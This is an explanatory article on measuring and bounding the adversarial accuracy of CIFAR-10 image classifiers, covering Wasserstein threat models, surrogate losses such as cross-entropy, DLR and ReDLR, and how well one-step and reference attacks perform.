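# Bounding the adversarial accuracy of a trained classifier with a reference attack and a surrogate loss

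## What is adversarial accuracy, and why is it bounded instead of computed?

Adversarial accuracy is the share of images that a trained classifier still labels correctly after an attacker has altered them as harmfully as a fixed budget allows. The alterations are small, often too small for a person to see, but they can reduce an ordinarily trained network's accuracy from about 95% to zero. Nobody can compute adversarial accuracy exactly for a network of useful size, so researchers try to bound it from above and below. In *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) proposed a pair of bounds that takes a second or two to compute for a hundred images. The upper bound is valid because it comes from an actual attack. The lower bound relies on an approximation for small budgets, and it is much less clear when it is a true lower bound.

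### Scores, labels and clean accuracy

An image classifier takes an image x and returns one number, called a logit, for each class. Its answer is the class with the largest logit. Bai and colleagues ran all their experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes, so their classifiers return ten logits per image. If a picture of a cat gets 4.1 for "cat", 3.8 for "dog" and less for every other class, the classifier is right by a margin of only 0.3.

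S is the set of all pairs (x, y) of an image and its true label for which the logit of y is strictly larger than every other logit, so a tie counts as an error. Clean accuracy, A = P(S), is the share of unaltered images whose pairs lie in S, where P is the distribution of labelled images. In practice, P is the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, weighted equally, and running each image through the network once gives A exactly.

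### What the budget means for one image

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour channels, so it consists of 3,072 numbers. An image file stores each number as an integer from 0 to 255, and the classifier receives it divided by 255, on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker adds a perturbation, which is a list of 3,072 changes. A norm measures the size of this list as a single number, and the budget δ is the largest size the attacker may use.

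Two norms dominate the literature.

- The l∞ norm is the largest single change in the list. A budget of 8/255 lets every number move up or down by at most 8 of the 255 steps, about 3% of the full range, and all 3,072 may move at once.
- The l2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A budget of 1/2 lets the attacker push one channel of one pixel by half the full range and leave everything else alone, or spread the change evenly, in which case each number moves by little more than two steps.

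A perturbation budget is meaningful only for a specified norm. Bai and colleagues roughly equate an l∞ attack that changes a third of the pixels by 4/255 with an l2 attack of size 1/2, since 1,024 changes of 4/255 have an l2 norm of 32 × 4/255, or about 0.502.

Either norm is a conventional substitute for the set of all altered images that a person would take for the original. *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2021) points out that this is the set one would ideally cover, but nobody can write it down. A real attacker has no reason to stay within these budgets, and a slight rotation of the picture can fool a network while far exceeding any of them.

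### One budget per image, or one budget for the whole set

Under the *pointwise threat*, which is the usual setting, the attacker may move each image by at most δ. Under the *distributional threat*, only an average of the perturbation sizes must stay within δ, so the attacker may move some images by more than δ if it moves others by less.

The Wasserstein distance makes this precise. It measures how far one has to move one collection of labelled images, P, to turn it into another, Q. Match the originals with the altered images and let d be the norm of the change within each pair, with d infinite if the labels differ, so that the attacker cannot simply relabel a picture. Then

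Wp(P, Q) = the smallest value, over all matchings, of (average of dᵖ)^(1/p).

For p = 2 this is the root mean square of the changes. For p = ∞ the largest change in the matching replaces the average, and the condition W∞(P, Q) ≤ δ is the pointwise threat again. A matching can also split an image's weight, for example by sending half to one altered version and half to another.

For example, suppose a test set has two images, both labelled correctly, and δ = 0.5 in the l2 norm. In the worst direction, the network mislabels the first image once it has moved by 0.3, and the second only at 0.6. Under the pointwise threat, each image can move by at most 0.5, so the attacker can make the network mislabel only the first image, and accuracy falls to 50%. Under the W2 threat, the limit applies to the root mean square of the two distances, so the attacker can move the second image further by moving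 the first one less. Moving the images by 0.3 and 0.6 gives √((0.09 + 0.36)/2), about 0.47, which is within the budget, and accuracy falls to zero.

Adversarial accuracy is the lowest accuracy that any permitted attack can force:

Aδ = inf { Q(S) : Wp(P, Q) ≤ δ }.

With no budget, adversarial accuracy Aδ equals clean accuracy A, and it can only fall as δ grows. At the same δ, it cannot be higher under the distributional threat than under the pointwise one, because every pointwise attack also satisfies the condition on the average. Bai and colleagues work mostly with *relative adversarial accuracy*, R = Aδ / A, which lies between 0 and 1. A network with 90% clean accuracy and 63% adversarial accuracy has R = 0.7. Since A is known, R and Aδ can each be calculated from the other.

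Adversarial accuracy doesn't show how small a perturbation is enough to fool a network. Siedel, Gupta and Morozov (2024), in *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers*, compare a network that withstands every perturbation up to just below the budget with one that withstands none. Both score 0%, so Siedel and colleagues prefer to report the adversarial distance, the average size of the smallest perturbation that changes the network's answer. Bai and colleagues object that such distances have no immediate connection with adversarial accuracy, especially when the attacker can shift budget between images. This is true of the average, but the full list of distances, one per image, would determine adversarial accuracy exactly, even in that case.

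### Why nobody can simply compute it

Suppose we knew the exact distance from each test image to the nearest image that the network mislabels, with zero for images it already gets wrong. Under the pointwise threat, Aδ would be the share of images whose distance exceeds δ. Under the W2 threat, the attacker would change the images with the smallest distances first, until the squared distances, averaged over the test set, reached δ². *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) describes this allocation as a fractional knapsack problem, which a computer can solve by sorting. The obstacle to computing Aδ is finding the distances.

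An attack cannot try every perturbation. Even if it changes pixels only in whole colour steps, a budget of 8/255 leaves up to 17 choices for each of the 3,072 numbers in an image, or about 10^3,780 altered versions. The count of errors cannot guide the search, because a tiny change to the pixels almost never changes the label, so the count stays flat until it suddenly jumps. Attacks therefore try to maximize a surrogate loss, a smoother score such as cross-entropy that tends to rise as the network comes closer to a mistake. Xia and colleagues trace two errors in measured robustness to this procedure. First, the image with the highest surrogate loss need not be one that the network mislabels. Second, the search may not find the highest loss, because the surrogate is a non-convex function of thousands of variables with many separate peaks, and a method that moves uphill can stop at a minor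 one.

Exact verification covers all perturbations together instead of sampling them, but it is hard to do for large networks. Many networks consist largely of ReLU units, which pass on a positive input and replace a negative one with zero. A unit is linear in either case, and so easy to handle, but each unit whose input can change sign within the budget can double the number of cases. Fifty such units can produce 2^50 cases, or roughly 10^15. Good solvers discard most cases without examining them, which makes small networks manageable, but the networks with the best adversarial accuracy are far too large for exact verification.

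### What an attack shows and what a proof shows

An attack proves that the network is vulnerable on an image by finding an altered version, within the budget, that the network mislabels. If the attack fails, a better search might still succeed, so the accuracy left after any attack is an upper bound on Aδ. A weak attack also gives a valid bound, but a loose one.

A lower bound requires a proof, called a certificate, for each image counted that no perturbation within the budget changes its label. The share of images with a certificate is a lower bound under the pointwise threat. An image without one may be vulnerable, or the proof method may have failed on it. Some quick methods estimate a safe distance from samples, but these estimates give no guarantee. Siedel and colleagues make this point about CLEVER, a popular score that extrapolates from gradients at random points near an image.

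### The reference accuracy

Almost all networks that keep meaningful accuracy under attack have gone through adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the training images and trains the network on the altered versions. According to Xia and colleagues, Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the method with a one-step attack, and Madry and colleagues strengthened it with a many-step attack.

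The usual test for such networks is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Three use the network's gradients, and the fourth only queries its outputs. An image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all four. RobustBench, a public leaderboard with a library of downloadable networks, applies AutoAttack to every entry. The paper *RobustBench* explains that the organisers restrict which kinds of model may enter and invite attacks tailored to particular defences, to discourage developers from building defences against AutoAttack alone.

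In April 2026, a WideResNet-94-16 ranked first on the leaderboard for CIFAR-10 at an l∞ budget of 8/255. It is a very large convolutional network trained with 300 million extra synthetic images. Its accuracy is 93.68% on clean images and 73.71% under AutoAttack, so R is at most 0.79. An ordinarily trained network on the same leaderboard has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% under AutoAttack. In 2025, Wu, Song and colleagues reported 74.97% for a transformer in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, but they measured this themselves, and their network was not on the leaderboard.

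AutoAttack is slow. Bai and colleagues needed 2,369 seconds to run it on 100 images with a WideResNet-70-16, and at that rate the full test set would take almost three days. Computing both of their bounds on the same images took 1.46 seconds.

The accuracy left after a strong, slow attack serves as the *reference accuracy*, a stand-in for the unknown true value. It is only an upper bound, and some values on the leaderboard have been too high. One team added an operator to the first-placed network and reached 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have ranked first, but an attack adapted to the operator lowered that to 73.10%. Another entry fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when someone tested it on perturbations built for a related network.

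The distributional threat had no standard attack, so Bai and colleagues used a 50-step attack of their own. Their results suggest that the choice of threat matters a good deal. Two WideResNet-70-16 networks have nearly the same pointwise accuracy at 8/255, 66.11% and 66.58%, but under the W2 threat the first keeps 59.34% and the second only 47.97%. It is hard to tell from these numbers how much of that difference comes from the networks and how much from an attack that happens to work better on one of them.

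The figures one can obtain therefore stand in this order:

true adversarial accuracy ≤ reference accuracy ≤ accuracy after a one-step attack.

The true value is lowest by definition. The strong attack should do at least as well as the single step, but this is guaranteed only if the strong attack includes the single step among its trials.

A proposed lower bound must lie below the true value, which is unknown, so the obvious check is to compare it with the reference accuracy. A bound above the reference accuracy is wrong, but one below it may still be above the true value. Le and colleagues report a case where this error could be large. On a ResNet-18, a fairly small convolutional network, under the W2 threat at 8/255, they measured 46.71% accuracy after the attack of Bai and colleagues and 25.19% after a newer attack of their own. The comparison may not be quite even, because Le and colleagues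 define their threat over all real pixel values while Bai and colleagues keep them between 0 and 1. Still, a claimed lower bound of 40% would have passed the check against the older figure, yet be more than 14 percentage points too high judging by the newer one.

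## How do cross-entropy, DLR and ReDLR stand in for the count of errors?

Both bounds that Bai and colleagues propose depend on a surrogate loss. The attack behind the upper bound follows the gradient of the loss, and the formula for the lower bound contains the average loss. Bai and colleagues use three losses: cross-entropy (CE), the difference-of-logits-ratio loss (DLR) and a rectified form of DLR (ReDLR). All three depend only on the logits and the correct label, but they differ in what we can infer from a given value about whether the network is right.

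### Cross-entropy and the size of the logits

Let t be the logit of the correct class. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, which one can read as the network's confidence in each class. The confidence in the correct class is p = eᵗ / (sum of eᶻ over the logits z of all classes), and cross-entropy is

CE = −log p = log(1 + sum of e^(z − t) over the wrong classes),

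with natural logarithms. It approaches 0 as the confidence in the correct class approaches 1, and it grows without limit as that confidence approaches 0.

Suppose there are three classes and class 1 is correct. With logits of (5, 3, 1), the network gives class 1 a probability of 87%, and the cross-entropy (CE) is log(1 + e⁻² + e⁻⁴) = 0.143. With logits of (3, 4, 1), the network predicts class 2, the probability of class 1 falls to 26%, and CE rises to log(1 + e + e⁻²) = 1.349.

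Multiplying every logit of a network by ten keeps the classes in the same order, so the network's labels do not change on any image, altered or not, and neither does its adversarial accuracy. But multiplying the first set of logits by ten, to (50, 30, 10), reduces CE to about 0.000000002.

This matters because an attack needs the gradient. CE changes with t at the rate p − 1, and with the logit of each wrong class at a rate equal to the confidence in that class. At (5, 3, 1) these rates are −0.133, 0.117 and 0.016. At (50, 30, 10) none of them exceeds about two billionths in size. The usual l∞ attack can still use a gradient this small, because it needs only the sign of each entry. But if the logits (5, 3, 1) are multiplied by 100, the largest rate is about 10⁻⁸⁷ in size, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, so the attack has no direction to follow.

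Croce and Hein (2020) demonstrated this on a published CIFAR-10 network in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, the paper that introduced AutoAttack. They used projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes many gradient steps and brings the image back within the budget after each one. With the original logits, almost every entry of the CE gradient was zero and 100 steps of PGD achieved little, so the network looked robust. Dividing the logits by a constant was enough to give a much better estimate of its adversarial accuracy.

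### DLR

The simplest cure for the ambiguity of CE is to look at the margin. Let r be the largest logit among the wrong classes. Then r − t is negative when the network is right, and zero or positive when it is wrong. Its size still depends on the scale of the logits, so Croce and Hein divide it by another difference of logits:

DLR = (r − t) / (m₁ − m₃),

where m₁ and m₃ are the largest and third-largest of all the logits. The loss therefore requires at least three classes.

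At (5, 3, 1), DLR is (3 − 5)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying the logits by ten multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by ten, so neither DLR nor its gradient with respect to the pixels changes. At (3, 4, 1), DLR is (4 − 3)/(4 − 1) = 0.333.

The denominator also affects the direction of the attack. CE rises when the logit of any wrong class increases, whereas DLR at (5, 3, 1) rises when the second logit increases but falls when the third does. An attack that follows DLR's gradient therefore tends to raise one wrong class to the level of the correct class without raising the others, which is what it takes to change the label.

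Near a three-way tie, a tiny change in the logits can move DLR across the whole range it has on correctly classified images, so DLR does not measure the distance to the nearest error. For example, logits of (0.01, 0, 0) are very close to a tie, yet DLR has its lowest possible value there, −1, because the second and third logits are equal. If the second logit rises by 0.01, DLR rises to 0 and the network is wrong, since a tie counts as an error.

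### ReDLR

DLR continues to rise after an image is misclassified. For example, with four classes and logits (0, 4, 3.9, 3.8), where class 1 is correct, DLR is 20. Pushing such an image further increases the average loss but doesn't lower accuracy, which is the attacker's aim. This is harmless under the pointwise threat, where each image has its own budget. But under the distributional threat the images share one budget, so the attacker wastes whatever it uses on an image that is already misclassified.

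Both CE and DLR lead an attack to waste budget on images that are already misclassified. Lowering the correct class's logit by 0.1 raises CE by about 0.014 at logits (5, 3, 1), where the network is right, but by about 0.075 at (3, 4, 1), where it is already wrong. DLR rises by about 0.013 and 0.033 respectively. An attack that distributes its budget according to the gradient would therefore tend to favour the misclassified image under either loss.

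Bai and colleagues argue that an effective distributional attack should do the opposite: leave the errors alone and move the images that are far from an error more aggressively. Their rectified loss is

ReDLR = DLR if the network is right, and 0 if it is wrong.

When the first class is correct, ReDLR is −0.5 for the logits (5, 3, 1) and 0 for (3, 4, 1). Its gradient is zero on every misclassified image, so the attack uses no more of its perturbation budget on those images. In experiments under the distributional threat, ReDLR worked better than cross-entropy or DLR.

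### What a value of the loss reveals about an error

If the network is wrong, it gives some other class at least as much confidence as the correct one, so p is at most 1/2 and CE is at least log 2. If the network is right, it gives the correct class more confidence than any of the other K − 1 classes, so p is above 1/K and CE is below log K. For ten classes, the ranges are as follows.

| Loss | Network is right | Network is wrong | Effect of multiplying all logits by ten |
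|---|---|---|---|
| CE | between 0 and log 10 = 2.303 | log 2 = 0.693 or more | changes |
| DLR | at least −1, below 0 | 0 or more | none |
| ReDLR | at least −1, below 0 | exactly 0 | none |

With ten classes, a CE below 0.693 means that the network is right, and a CE of 2.303 or more means that it is wrong. Between these values, it could be either. For example, the network can be right when it gives the correct class a probability of only 11%, if every other class gets less, and wrong when it gives the correct class 49%, if another class gets more. This range widens as the number of classes grows and disappears only when there are two. DLR and ReDLR have no such range, because each is negative exactly when the network is right.

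### How maximising cross-entropy can miss an error

Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, show that an attacker can maximise CE and still miss an error. Suppose there are ten classes and the attacker can reach two altered versions of an image. On version A, the network gives the correct class 11% confidence, one rival 9% and each of the other eight 10%. On version B, it gives the correct class 49%, one rival 51% and the others almost none. CE is higher on A, so the attacker chooses A, which the network classifies correctly, and misses the error on B.

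The classifier is wrong only on B. CE is higher on A (−log 0.11 = 2.207) than on B (−log 0.49 = 0.713), so an attacker who maximises CE will choose A and count the image as robust. DLR is −1 on A and slightly above 0 on B, so an attacker who maximises DLR will choose B and find the error.

Robey and colleagues work through a complete example to show that a single network can produce both outputs within the budget. Their classifier is linear, and its images have two pixels, x₁ and x₂. Its three logits are (−x₂, −x₁, x₁). The image is (0, −1), which gives logits (1, 0, 0). The correct class is 1, and the l2 budget is 0.8.

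- The highest CE within the budget is at (0, −0.2). The logits there are (0.2, 0, 0), so the network is still right, and CE is 0.970.
- At (0.566, −0.434), also within the budget, the logits are (0.434, −0.566, 0.566). The network answers "class 3", but CE is only 0.920.

A better search would not help, because (0, −0.2) is the true maximum of CE. The maximum is there because CE adds up the contributions of all the wrong classes. Two wrong classes that both score slightly below the correct class can contribute more than one that scores slightly above it and another that scores far below it.

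Xia and colleagues had pointed out the same failure in 2021 and saw signs of it in an adversarially trained VGG-16, a convolutional network. They attacked it using PGD with CE and recorded how much CE rose on each CIFAR-10 image. Successful attacks mostly raised CE more than failed ones, but the two groups overlapped. In the ten failed attacks with the largest rises, the network's confidence was spread over many classes, much as on version A. When Xia and colleagues added 21 other losses to their l∞ attacks, accuracy under attack fell from 61.9% to 56.5%, so CE alone had missed errors on about 5% of the images.

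As a remedy, Robey and colleagues propose taking each wrong class in turn, searching for the altered image on which its logit exceeds t by the most, and keeping the one with the largest difference. For CIFAR-10 this means nine searches per image. They prove that if the largest difference is positive, the attacker has found an error, and if it is negative, no error exists within the budget. The exact maximum of DLR offers the same assurance, since DLR always has the same sign as r − t. In practice, a gradient search on a deep network may stop well short of the maximum, so a negative value from the search doesn't prove that no error exists.

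Robey and colleagues explain that CE works so well for training because the average of CE divided by log 2 is an upper bound on the share of errors. The bound holds because CE divided by log 2 is at least 1 on every error and never negative. If training brings this average down to 0.05, the network misclassifies at most 5% of the images in the average. An attacker who pushes the same average up can't be sure of causing more errors, because the upper bound can rise while the share of errors stays the same.

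Even for training, the guarantees are weaker when there is an attacker. Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021) proved in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* that, for two classes and without assumptions about the data, minimising a continuous surrogate loss under attack need not minimise errors under attack.

### Why the adversarial loss can rank networks wrongly

When images share a budget, maximising the average loss may not maximise the number of errors, even if the loss has the right sign on every image. Suppose two images both have a ReDLR of −1, and the budget allows only one of two attacks. The first turns one image into an error and leaves the other unchanged, giving an average loss of −0.5 and an accuracy of 50%. The second brings both images to −0.4, so the average loss is −0.4 and accuracy is still 100%. An attacker who maximises average ReDLR will therefore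 choose the second attack.

The trouble here is that ReDLR varies among correctly classified images, so an attack can raise the average without causing an error. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Le and colleagues examine what such variation does to comparisons between classifiers. They rank classifiers in two ways: by their error under the strongest attack, which is 1 − Aδ, and by their adversarial loss, the largest average surrogate loss that an attack within the budget can cause. Their first theorem states exactly when the two rankings agree for every finite set of images, every budget and every pair of classifiers. They agree only if the loss has the form

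loss = b + a × (1 if the network is wrong, 0 if it is right),

where a is a positive constant and b may depend on the label but on nothing else. In other words, the loss has to be the count of errors itself, up to a change of units and a fixed offset for each class. This holds for the pointwise threat and for every distributional one.

A loss of this form works because the attacker cannot change labels, so the offsets add the same amount to every classifier's loss. Conversely, suppose a loss takes both a low and a high value on correctly classified images, and two classifiers have logits that do not react to small perturbations, so an attack changes nothing. One classifier has the low value on almost every image but makes a few errors, while the other makes no errors but has the high value everywhere. If the errors are rare enough, the first classifier has the lower average loss and so appears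 better. CE, DLR and ReDLR all vary among correctly classified images, so none of them passes the test.

The second theorem of Le and colleagues shows how badly CE and DLR can misrank classifiers. At any positive budget, one can construct a set of images and two classifiers such that the first has an error under attack arbitrarily close to 100%, the second has no error under attack, and the first still has the lower adversarial loss. ReDLR also satisfies the theorem's condition, because its values on correctly classified images range from −1 to just below its value on errors.

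For example, under the pointwise threat, suppose that ten images have the same label and that the attacker can turn nine of them, but not the tenth, into the same altered image.

- The first classifier has a DLR of −1 everywhere except on that altered image, where it is wrong and DLR is 0. The attacker moves nine images there. Adversarial accuracy is 10%, and the adversarial loss is (9 × 0 − 1)/10 = −0.1.
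- The second classifier has a DLR of −0.05 everywhere. Adversarial accuracy is 100%, and the adversarial loss is −0.05.

Both classifiers are right on all ten unaltered images. The first looks better by adversarial loss, even though the attacker can reduce its accuracy to 10% and cannot reduce the second's at all.

The proof allows any function from images to logits, including one that goes wrong at a single isolated point, but the logits of an ordinary network change continuously with the pixels. The theorem also doesn't establish how common misranking is. Le and colleagues therefore looked for examples among networks from RobustBench. They compared a ResNet-18 with eight other networks on the CIFAR-10 test images. One of the eight had both higher accuracy under attack and a higher CE than the ResNet-18 under each of the W1, W2 and pointwise threats.

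Le and colleagues also built an extreme case for each of the eight pairs of networks, using a single unaltered test image. One network mislabels the image. The other correctly labels the image and every altered version that the search produced, yet has the higher CE. CE therefore ranks the networks in the wrong order, even though their errors on that image are 100% and 0%. Le and colleagues chose these images to produce misranking, so the cases show that trained networks do produce outputs in the range where CE is ambiguous, but not how often. The comparison on the whole test set is better evidence that misranking matters in practice, though it covers only one pair of networks and uses losses found by a search, which may be below the true maxima.

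These theorems are about ranking classifiers, and they do not rule out using a surrogate loss to bound one classifier's adversarial accuracy. Even when CE ranks two networks wrongly, every error of either network has a CE of at least log 2. A bound that relied only on this fact would be valid for both networks, though it might be much looser for one than the other.

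## How does an attack give the upper bound?

Any attack that stays within the budget gives an upper bound on adversarial accuracy. The challenge is finding a reasonably tight bound with very little computation. Bai and colleagues use a single step and get its direction and length for each image from a formula for how fast the adversarial loss V(δ) grows with the budget.

Earlier work on the distributional threat mostly used duality, which turns the search for the worst attack into a minimisation over one extra variable but doesn't give an explicit formula for the attack. Researchers who trained networks with the distributional threat in mind therefore still tested them with pointwise attacks, as Bai and colleagues point out.

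### The slope of the adversarial loss

Bartl, Drapeau and colleagues studied worst-case averages like V(δ) in *Sensitivity analysis of Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization problems* (2020), and Bai and colleagues apply their theorem to classifiers:

V(δ) = V(0) + δΥ + o(δ).

Here Υ is the slope of V at zero, and o(δ) is an error that becomes negligible compared with δ as δ shrinks to zero. To find the slope and the attack that achieves it, we first work out which direction to move each image, and then how far.

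If an attacker changes an image by a small perturbation u, the loss J rises by about ⟨∇J, u⟩, which is the gradient of J with respect to the pixels, multiplied by u entry by entry and added up. The most that a perturbation of size s can raise the loss is about s × g, where g is the *dual norm* of the gradient. For example, an image with only two numbers might have a gradient of (3, −4).

- With an l∞ budget, the attacker can change both numbers by s, so the best perturbation is (s, −s) and the loss rises by 7s. The dual of the l∞ norm is the sum of the absolute values.
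- With an l2 budget, the best perturbation points along the gradient. It is (0.6s, −0.8s), and the loss rises by 5s. The l2 norm is its own dual.

It remains to choose a distance sᵢ for each image i, given its gradient norm gᵢ. The attacker wants the average of sᵢgᵢ to be as large as possible, while the average of sᵢᵖ may not exceed δᵖ. Hölder's inequality says that the average of sᵢgᵢ is at most δΥ, where

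Υ = (average of gᵢ^q)^(1/q), with 1/p + 1/q = 1,

and that the attacker reaches this maximum with

sᵢ = δ × (gᵢ / Υ)^(q − 1).

The one-step attack moves every image by its sᵢ in its best direction.

Under the pointwise threat, p is infinite and q is 1. The exponent q − 1 is then zero, so every image moves by the full δ, regardless of the size of its gradient. With the l∞ norm, each pixel value goes up or down by δ, depending on the sign of its gradient entry. This is the fast gradient sign method, the one-step attack that Goodfellow and colleagues used for the first adversarial training.

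For p = 2, q is also 2, and each image moves a distance proportional to its gradient norm. Suppose two images have gradient norms 1 and 3. Then Υ = √((1 + 9)/2) = 2.236, so the first image moves by δ/2.236 = 0.447δ and the second by 3δ/2.236 = 1.342δ. The root mean square of the two distances is δ. The average loss rises by about (0.447 × 1 + 1.342 × 3)δ/2 = 2.236δ, compared with 2δ if both images had moved by δ. If the first image had a gradient of zero, as every misclassified image does under ReDLR, it would not move and the second could move by 1.414δ.

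The theorem assumes that the loss is Lipschitz, meaning that the difference in loss between two inputs is at most a fixed multiple of the distance between them. Bai and colleagues observe that any continuously differentiable loss satisfies this, because pixel values lie between 0 and 1. DLR and ReDLR can change arbitrarily fast near a three-way tie of the logits, so they violate the assumption if the network produces such ties.

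Even where the assumption holds, the theorem doesn't determine how small δ has to be for the straight line to be accurate. Bai and colleagues have no theoretical result on this either. They report that for most of their networks, an l∞ budget of 8/255 is already large enough that the line underestimates V(δ).

### Why the bound holds at any budget

The *one-step upper bound*, Ru, is the accuracy after this single step divided by clean accuracy. If a network labels 9,000 of 10,000 test images correctly before the step and 7,200 after it, Ru is 0.8. Computing Ru takes one gradient for each image and one more run of the altered image through the network. Under the W2 threat, the attacker must compute the gradients of all the images before altering any of them, since Υ is an average over the whole set.

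Ru is a valid upper bound even when δ is far too large for the expansion to be accurate. The attacker uses the expansion only to choose the perturbations, and the bound holds as long as these stay within the budget. They do because the Wasserstein distance is the smallest transport cost over all matchings, and pairing each image with its own altered version is one matching, with a cost of at most δ. If some pixels end up outside the range from 0 to 1, setting them to the nearest permitted value only makes the perturbation smaller.

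A large budget makes the upper bound loose, but the bound is still valid. The gradient describes the loss only near the original image, so a long step in that direction may pass over an error or miss it. The step can even turn a misclassified image into a correctly classified one, and the attacker would then do better to leave that image unchanged.

### Repeating the step

An attacker can improve on the one-step attack by taking many short steps and computing a new gradient after each. Bai and colleagues call this Wasserstein projected gradient descent (W-PGD). In each step, the attacker moves every image by the one-step formula, with a small step size α in place of δ, and projects the images back into the budget if they have left it. For the pointwise l∞ threat, W-PGD is the same as ordinary PGD.

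Under the distributional threat, the projection must handle all the images together. In its full form, an optimal-transport solver matches the original images to the altered ones so that the distance d between the two sets is as small as possible. The projection then multiplies every displacement by δ/d. The solver was too slow for the experiments, so Bai and colleagues always matched each image with its own altered version. This never exceeds the budget, because the optimal matching can't give a larger distance. It probably leaves little of the budget unused, because two different photographs are usually much further apart than a photograph and its altered version.

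Multiplying every displacement by the same factor is a crude way to stay within the budget. Suppose the budget is 0.5 and the attacker has moved two images by 0.6 and 0.8, far enough for the network to mislabel both. The root mean square of these distances is 0.707, so the projection multiplies both by 0.5/0.707, reducing them to 0.424 and 0.566. If the errors begin at distances of 0.5 and 0.7, the network labels both images correctly again. Further steps may make it mislabel one of them, but the procedure does not make the attacker give up on the second image to be sure of the first.

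### The reference attacks, and why the loss matters

Bai and colleagues need a stronger attack to compare their bounds with, and they use a different one for each setting. For the pointwise threat at the RobustBench leaderboard's budgets, 8/255 in the l∞ norm and 1/2 in the l2 norm, they use the leaderboard's AutoAttack results. AutoAttack has three gradient-based parts. Two are versions of PGD, one with the CE loss and one with the DLR loss, and the third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error.

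AutoAttack would have taken too long at the smaller budgets of 2/255, 4/255, 1/8 and 1/4, so they used 50-step PGD with the CE and DLR losses, which is a weaker reference than AutoAttack. They left one network out of their l∞ tables because its accuracy under PGD was very different from its accuracy under AutoAttack.

For the W2 threat, the reference attack is 50 steps of W-PGD with ReDLR. Each attack took between 1 and 12 hours on a single graphics processor, roughly 50 times as long as computing the two bounds.

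The choice of ReDLR makes a large difference. Bai and colleagues compared the losses on networks from RobustBench and reported the average accuracy left after each attack:

| Attack | Threat | l∞ budget 8/255 | l2 budget 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | pointwise | 57.66% | 75.78% |
| W-PGD with CE | W2 | 61.32% | 74.62% |
| W-PGD with DLR | W2 | 79.00% | 78.69% |
| W-PGD with ReDLR | W2 | 45.46% | 61.69% |

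An attacker with the W2 budget could reuse AutoAttack's perturbations, so the true adversarial accuracy under the W2 threat with the l∞ norm is at most 57.66%. W-PGD leaves accuracy at 61.32% with the CE loss and 79.00% with DLR, so with either loss it is a weaker attack than AutoAttack, even though its budget allows more perturbations. Only ReDLR gives the expected drop, to about 12 percentage points below AutoAttack's accuracy.

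Much of this is shared budget wasted on misclassified images, which ReDLR was designed to prevent. For p = 2, the attack moves each image in proportion to its gradient norm, which under CE and DLR is often larger for images that are already misclassified.

DLR probably does worst because its gradient can be arbitrarily large on misclassified images. Consider an example with four classes, where class 1 is correct. The network classifies an image with logits (5, 3, 1, 0) correctly, and DLR changes by at most 0.25 per unit change in any one logit. The network misclassifies a second image with logits (0, 4, 3.9, 3.8). There the denominator of DLR is only 0.2, and raising the fourth logit increases DLR at a rate of 100. If the logits of both images respond equally strongly to the pixels, almost the whole budget goes to the second image, where it achieves nothing because that image is already misclassified.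 The corresponding rates for CE never exceed 1.

### How strong is W-PGD?

W-PGD with ReDLR is much better than W-PGD with the other two losses, but it may still be far from the strongest possible attack. Le and colleagues tested it against an attack that looks for a nearby error for each image and then selects the errors that are worth the perturbation they require, rather than trying to raise an average loss.

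The attacker starts from each correctly classified image and tries the rival classes with the highest logits. It tries three rivals for CIFAR-10, five for CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and ten for ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). For each rival, the attacker repeatedly moves the image by a quarter of the budget in the direction that raises the rival's logit fastest relative to the correct one. It stops when the network mislabels the image or after 16 steps, so the search can extend to four times the budget. If it finds an error, it halves the last step eight times, locating the point where the label changes to within about a thousandth of the budget. Across all rivals, the attacker keeps the error closest to the original image.

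A linear programme then divides the budget. Its variables are the shares of each image's weight that the attacker moves to each candidate point or leaves at the original. The programme maximises the total weight on errors under two constraints. The shares of each image must add up to its weight, and the average of the distances raised to the power p, weighted by these shares, must not exceed δᵖ. When each image has one candidate error, this is the fractional knapsack problem described earlier, and the solution splits at most one image's weight between two points.

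In the example with two images and a budget of 0.5, the squared distances may add up to 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. The error at distance 0.5 uses 0.25 of this total, and the remaining 0.25 covers 51% of the 0.49 needed for the error at 0.7. Accuracy falls to about 24%, whereas the rescaled perturbations left it at 100%. Without locating the start of each error, the attacker would have to use the original distances of 0.6 and 0.8, and accuracy would fall only to 39%.

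At p = 2 and 8/255, this attack left the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with 25.19% accuracy, while W-PGD left it with 46.71%. Bai and colleagues measured 46.58% for W-PGD on the same network, so a poor rerun does not explain the difference. The two studies used different pixel ranges, which may explain some of it.

Le and colleagues also applied the linear programme to W-PGD. They collected its altered images at the normal budget and at four times that budget, moved each misclassified one back towards the original image until the label was about to change, and used the programme to choose among the resulting points. This separates the effect of better allocation from the effect of a better search. The averages for plain W-PGD are calculated from the results for the individual networks. The averages at p = 2 with the l∞ norm are as follows.

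| Images | Networks | Budget | Plain W-PGD | W-PGD's points, budget reallocated | New search, budget reallocated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 8/255 | 45.56% | 33.63% | 29.52% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4 | 8/255 | 23.24% | 14.21% | 9.08% |
| ImageNet | 4 | 4/255 | 35.10% | 25.06% | 17.71% |

More than half of the improvement on each collection comes from handling W-PGD's points better. The new search adds another 4 to 7 percentage points, and on CIFAR-10 it takes an average of 21 minutes per network, compared with 49 for W-PGD's points. On every network but one, it lowered accuracy at p = 2 more than any other search tested. The exception was an ordinarily trained network, whose accuracy every attack reduced to zero.

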